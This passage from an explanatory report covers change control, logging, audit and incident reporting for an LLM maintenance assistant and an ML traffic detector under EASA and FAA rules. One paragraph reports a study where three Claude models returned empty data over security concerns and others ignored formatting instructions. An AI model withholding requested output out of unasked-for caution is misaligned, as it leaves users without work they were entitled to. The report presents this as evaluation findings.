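A regional airline that sends 27 questions a day won't persuade a large cloud company to rewrite its terms, but its contract is with the vendor, which may be a small company that needs the customer. The vendor controls the prompt, its own filters and the choice of adapter, gateway and host, so it can accept most of the sample terms without asking anyone. It can also choose a host that gives six months' notice over one that gives 14 days. If the vendor can't share details, Foley suggests placing them in escrow with a neutral third party, arranging an outside security review, or disclosing them in stages under stricter confidentiality. Several airlines that use the same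 assistant could also ask for these terms together.

Reserved capacity, meaning computers set aside for one customer, is another way to get stability without special terms. OpenAI may provide it after a model's normal shutdown. As of December 2025, Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy* let customers keep a model past its end date by moving to reserved capacity. Databricks later set the same end date, 2 October 2026, for ordinary and reserved use of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this doesn't always work. Azure doesn't upgrade reserved deployments automatically, but it doesn't extend their retirement dates.

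For an open-weight model, reserved capacity can be a rented server that runs only the assistant. If a suitable chip cost $2 an hour, a year would cost $17,520, or about $1.75 for each of the 10,000 questions. The airline could rent the server itself and have the vendor deliver the adapter, prompt and software as signed files, so that no change would take effect until the airline installed it. The airline would then have to maintain the server and diagnose faults itself.

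If the vendor accepts neither the terms nor one of these arrangements, the airline should allow the assistant only as a verified use.

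## Approving changes and keeping records in service

Whether the vendor sends a change notice or the airline's own tests raise an alarm, somebody has to decide if mechanics may keep using the maintenance assistant. A notice leaves time to decide before the change takes effect. By the time of an alarm, mechanics may have been using the changed system for days. Otherwise the work is the same:

1. Hold or restrict the use. After a notice, the airline keeps the approved version in service. After an alarm, it requires mechanics to work through the fault tree first, or it switches the assistant off.
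2. Identify what changed, by comparing the hashes, settings and route with the approved configuration.
3. Classify the change by how much of the safety evidence it undermines.
4. Repeat the tests that the change affects.
5. Approve the new version or roll back to the old one.
6. Update the approved configuration with the new hashes, the test results, the time of the switch and the name of the person who approved it. The old entry stays on file.

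The second step often fails with a hosted model. Chishti and colleagues note that new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness could each change the answers, and outsiders can't tell which did unless the provider discloses more. Because the assistant's base model is open, engineers who have the approved files can replace one part at a time on their own machine and see which replacement reproduces the new answers. If they still can't explain the change, the restriction should stay, because an airline that approves an unidentified configuration will have no known configuration to compare against at the next alarm.

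Rolling back is usually faster than approving a new version, since the evidence for the old version still applies. Engineers confirm the hashes and run a short test, but they have to restore all the parts together. If the vendor rewrote the prompt to suit a new adapter, the old adapter with the new prompt is a combination that nobody has tested.

Holding a change to the traffic detector means that mechanics don't load the new file. A fault in the file already on board is harder to deal with. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Concept Paper Issue 02) suggests a switch, where relevant, so that the user can turn off an AI function whose wrong outputs are distracting. Turning off the detector also stops its correct alerts.

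### Minor and major changes under Part 21

The EU and American rules on approving aircraft designs are both numbered Part 21, and both divide design changes into minor and major. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, which sets out the European rules with their guidance, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The American definition in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* is nearly identical.

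The class determines who approves the change and how much work the applicant must do. In Europe, an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself if it has that privilege. For a major change, the applicant sends EASA a certification programme that identifies the configuration to be changed, every area affected and the compliance work to repeat. Only the holder of the aircraft's type certificate can apply this way. A company that sold the traffic detector as a retrofit for other manufacturers' aircraft would instead need a supplemental type certificate, the usual approval for modifying another manufacturer's aircraft.

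In the United States, a minor change can be approved before the FAA sees any data on it, provided the FAA accepts the approval method. For a major change, the applicant supplies the data, shows compliance and signs a statement certifying it.

Under EASA's guidance, a change is major if, for example, it alters the special conditions in the certification basis, uses compliance methods that EASA hasn't previously accepted for that kind of change, or involves a "considerable" amount of new or reassessed evidence. The applicant should record the reasons for its classification and consult EASA if in doubt.

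Another rule covers software whose failure would have catastrophic, hazardous or major effects ("major" here describes the failure, not the change). Software is graded from Level A (the most critical) to Level E. A change to Level A or B code is major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. A change to Level C code is major if the code is "deeply changed", for example by re-engineering it for a new processor.

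A manufacturer would have a weak argument that retraining a model only varies parameters, even though engineers also call model weights parameters. If engineers had verified the traffic detector with cut-offs from 0.45 to 0.60, moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.55 would fit the exception's logic. But they would have tested only one set of weights, not a range for each of the millions of weights that work together.

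The Level A and B rule will rarely apply, because under Issue 02 EASA will initially accept only applications whose AI parts contain nothing at those levels. A new detector model is therefore likely to be Level C or lower, where the question is whether retraining counts as a deep change. Retraining changes almost every number in the model but not the program that runs it.

### How an adapter, a compressed file and a new host would be classed

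No rule in force answers this question directly. Issue 02 acknowledges that changes to approved AI designs may need new classification criteria. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study based on standards and expert interviews, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. It proposes monitoring for drift and overseeing retraining, but only as a concept.

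The classes below are therefore judgements. The detector has no adapter or host, so the table uses the nearest equivalents.

| Change | Traffic detector | Maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter, or retrained weights | Probably major, because engineers have to repeat most of the tests | Full retest |
| Quantised file | Arguably minor if the outputs stay within tolerances that EASA has accepted, and otherwise major | Full retest on the file that the host serves |
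| New host, or a new onboard processor | Probably major, since the guidance uses a change of processor as its example for Level C code | Full retest, and a new look at the security risks |

Fitting the detector to an existing type for the first time is an easier case. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition for machine learning that supplements the rules for small aeroplanes. Adding it to the certification basis would make the installation a major change. Later retraining under the same condition wouldn't change the basis, so it wouldn't be major for that reason. The condition applies the objectives in Issue 01 of the Concept Paper (2021), and the manufacturer should agree with EASA which issue governs a model retrained today.

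Under the American rules, a change is automatically "significant" if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Retraining the detector to work at night could meet that test if the FAA had certified it for daylight only. The manufacturer might then have to meet newer airworthiness requirements in the affected area, although light aircraft get some relief.

Part 21 doesn't cover the assistant because it isn't part of any aircraft's design. Part-145, the EU's rules for maintenance organisations, requires prior approval for changes such as a new scope of work or a new accountable manager, but a new version of a software tool isn't on that list. The airline therefore has to write its own classes of change and show them to its inspector. A simple rule would be to treat any change that could alter an answer as major and the rest as minor.

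Operators of ground equipment for air traffic management had a similar gap in guidance. When asked how to tell major changes from minor ones, EASA replied in *Classification or notification of changes* (January 2024) that later guidance would clarify the difference.

### A gate that blocks bad updates

In an April 2026 paper, Chishti and colleagues propose a way to decide whether a changed model may enter service. The organisation that uses the model writes down how the model must behave, with a measurable limit for each requirement. It groups test questions by the risk they represent and scores each group separately, so that a good average can't hide poor results in one group. A gate compares the scores with the limits, and any failure blocks the update until somebody has reviewed it.

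Their example is an assistant that writes software. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, including some mandatory ones. All its structured data must have the right format, and its code must have no security violations. For the maintenance assistant, the requirements might look like this:

| Group of test questions | Requirement | What blocks the update |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in flight controls and hydraulics | Names the right component | An error rate above the approved version's by more than a set margin |
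| All faults | Cites the current manual revision | Any missing or outdated citation |
| Faults with no answer in the manual | Says that it has no answer | Any invented procedure |
| Questions in which the mechanic suggests a wrong cause | Disagrees | More agreement than from the approved version |

A 100-question test that allows no failures can still miss a problem that affects only a few answers in a hundred.

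Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran them by hand. Outputs varied most between models on the structured-output tasks. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Some models added explanations although the prompt asked for code only. Three models returned empty data because of security concerns, while Haiku 3.5 filled in the data.

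These failures are realistic, and any of them could break a program that reads a model's output automatically. But the trial is weak evidence for the gate. It mostly compared differently named models that customers choose between, rather than one service before and after an update. The paper gives no pass rates or overall scores, so readers can't check its claim that overall scores hide such problems. It also reports that database functions remained stable, although one failed a day after passing. The trial ran each prompt at most five times, which is too few, since a prompt that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing all five runs.

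Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough. They call the trial exploratory, and it didn't test whether a gate would make a service safer.

The gate also depends on someone being able to refuse an update when it arrives. Nobody can refuse a silent update, so the airline would instead have to run the gate on a schedule and block mechanics from using the system.

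Another weakness is the temptation to rerun a failed test. If a bad version has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The airline should count every run and allow a repeat only when engineers have found a fault in the test itself.

### What to log with each answer

After a change, the airline needs to know which configuration produced each past answer. The vendor's software should record the following with every answer:

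| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date and time, to the second | Places the answer before or after a change |
| Model identifier and manifest hash | Identifies the base model |
| Adapter hash and scaling | Detects a new file under an old name |
| Prompt and filter versions | Shows which instructions and blocks applied |
| Host, region and server group | Separates answers from affected and unaffected machines |
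| Provider's request number | Lets the host find its own record of the request |
| Temperature, random seed and other settings | Helps engineers repeat the answer |
| Question, answer and work order number | Connects the answer to an aircraft |
| Component the mechanic replaced | Shows whether the mechanic followed the suggestion |

The record should contain the model identifier that the service returned, not the one the vendor's software requested. The host has to supply some entries, such as the server group, and the vendor may need to negotiate for them.

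Logging 40 answers a day at about 4 kilobytes each would take less than 60 megabytes a year. The airline should copy the log to its own storage every day and hash each day's file, so that nobody can edit an old entry unnoticed. The log also shows which mechanic asked each question, and if managers used it to rate staff, mechanics would probably stop asking honest questions.

In Issue 02, EASA distinguishes three uses of data recorded by equipment such as the traffic detector: the operator's safety monitoring, the manufacturer's continuing assessment of the product, and accident investigation. Recording should start automatically before or when the system begins operating, and continue until it stops. Engineers should be able to use the data to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs around an error. A list of alerts would leave out aircraft the detector missed, so the detector would have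 to save images. Saving one 500-kilobyte image a second would take 1.8 gigabytes an hour. The detector could overwrite old images and keep those from the minutes around an event that the pilot marks.

### How long to keep the records

Aviation rules set minimum periods for maintenance records:

| Who keeps the records | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| EU maintenance organisation, under Part-145 | 3 years after it releases the aircraft or component |
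| US repair station | 2 years after it approves the item for return to service |
| US airline, for most routine work | 1 year, or until other work repeats or supersedes it |
| Holder of a design approval in the EU | No fixed number of years; as long as continued airworthiness requires |

These rules don't mention the outputs of AI models, so the airline could argue that an assistant's suggestion, like a conversation between two mechanics, isn't a maintenance record. But an investigator will want to see the suggestion if it determined which part the mechanic replaced, so the airline should keep the assistant's log at least as long as the record of the work.

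The airline also needs to keep the files that the log refers to, since a hash is of little use if every copy of the adapter is lost. Ten old adapters of 34 megabytes each take up just 340 megabytes, and the airline needs to store the 14-gigabyte base model only once per version.

### A recall that starts nine days late

Suppose the airline has extended the assistant to a second base, and it now answers one question for each of 40 work orders a day. An alarm leads the host to admit that it changed some of its servers nine days earlier. Engineers must then review 9 × 40 = 360 work orders.

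If the logs show which server group answered each question, far fewer work orders may need review. For example, if 16% of the requests went to the altered servers, the highest hourly share in Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, about 58 work orders would need review. At 20 minutes each, that would take an engineer about 19 hours instead of 120.

The saving depends on how the host routed the questions. If each work order had three questions and the host routed them independently, the chance that at least one reached an altered server would be 1 − 0.84³, or 41%, and about 147 work orders would need review. If follow-up questions stayed on the same server, as they tended to in Anthropic's case, the number would be closer to 58. The airline should therefore count affected work orders from the log instead of estimating them from the host's percentage.

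The date the change began matters as much, because if the host can't say when it made the change, the review has to go back to the last test that showed no change. If that test was 13 days before the alarm, the review has to cover 520 work orders.

Engineers should first check aircraft that are still flying after a repair to a critical system, and any defect that a supervisor deferred. They can then ask the approved version the same questions. If its answer differs from the logged one and the mechanic followed the logged one, somebody should inspect the aircraft. If the answers agree, the case is less urgent, though the approved version makes mistakes too. The component entry in the log also shows which mechanics ignored the assistant, and engineers can check their work orders last.

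### Rebuilding the history of one answer

An auditor can test all these records by picking one past answer and rebuilding its full chain. The auditor should start from a signed work order rather than the log, because a sample from the log would miss any answer that was never logged. A night shift during an outage is a good choice, since emergency routes are most likely to be used then.

Here is an invented result for a work order from seven months ago:

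| Link | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work order to answer | Log entry with the same number | Holds |
| Answer to host | Provider's request number, matched in the host's log | Breaks: the host deletes its logs after 90 days |
| Adapter name to file | Hash in the log, matched with an archived file | Holds |
| Adapter to training data | Signed attestation from the training service | Breaks: it doesn't identify the version of the maintenance records |
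| Base model to publisher | Commit, original hashes and the host's conversion record | Holds |
| Prompt version to text | Archived text with a matching hash | Holds |
| Configuration to approval | Approval in force on that date, with test results | Breaks: the airline signed it two days after the switch |

The late approval is the most urgent, because mechanics used an unapproved configuration for two days and somebody has to review the answers it gave. Because the host's log is missing, the airline has only the vendor's account of the route. The airline can't recover the log, but it can require longer retention from now on. The gap in the training data matters most if the adapter performs badly on one type of aircraft, since nobody could check whether the records covered that type.

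If the links are correct, the auditor can ask engineers to load the archived files and repeat the question with the logged settings. Hardware affects the arithmetic, so the answer may differ even if the log is correct, but a completely different diagnosis needs explaining.

One intact chain doesn't show that the others are intact. Five from different months and both bases would be better evidence. The same exercise works for the detector, tracing from the hash on one aircraft back to the training run.

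Under Issue 02, outside parties, including the approving authority, should be able to audit safety-related AI systems. EASA's September 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask which evidence they can review directly and which needs an independent assessor. An airline that has rebuilt a few chains can answer both questions.

### Reporting occurrences

Some problems found this way must also be reported to the authority. Under the EU's Regulation 376/2014, an organisation must do this within 72 hours of becoming aware of the occurrence. If it identifies a safety risk, it must send preliminary findings within 30 days and, in principle, final ones within three months. The airline shouldn't delay its report until the host explains the fault, which could take weeks.

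It is less clear which of the assistant's failures must be reported. The EU's list of reportable maintenance events includes the wrong assessment of a serious defect, and misleading maintenance data that could lead to significant errors. If a mechanic followed a bad suggestion and released an aircraft with a serious fault, the event is probably reportable, whatever the cause. If the mechanic caught the mistake, it may not be, because the assistant's answers aren't approved maintenance data. The airline can still report it voluntarily, and should at least record it internally, since several caught mistakes in a week may be the first sign that the model has changed. If an attack caused the failure, Part-IS separately requires a report, also within 72 hours.

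In the United States, a repair station must report a serious failure or defect in an aircraft or component within 96 hours. This requirement doesn't cover a faulty text box, but it might cover damage from a wrong repair.

The traffic detector fits the existing rules better. If the manufacturer finds that its model could create an unsafe condition, it has 72 hours to tell EASA. The FAA allows 24 hours for defects on its own list. The authority can then issue an airworthiness directive that orders operators to replace the file or switch the detector off. EASA also includes a standard note in its directives inviting reports of similar defects in products that the directive doesn't cover. Another manufacturer that had trained its detector on the same images would have good reason to send such a report.
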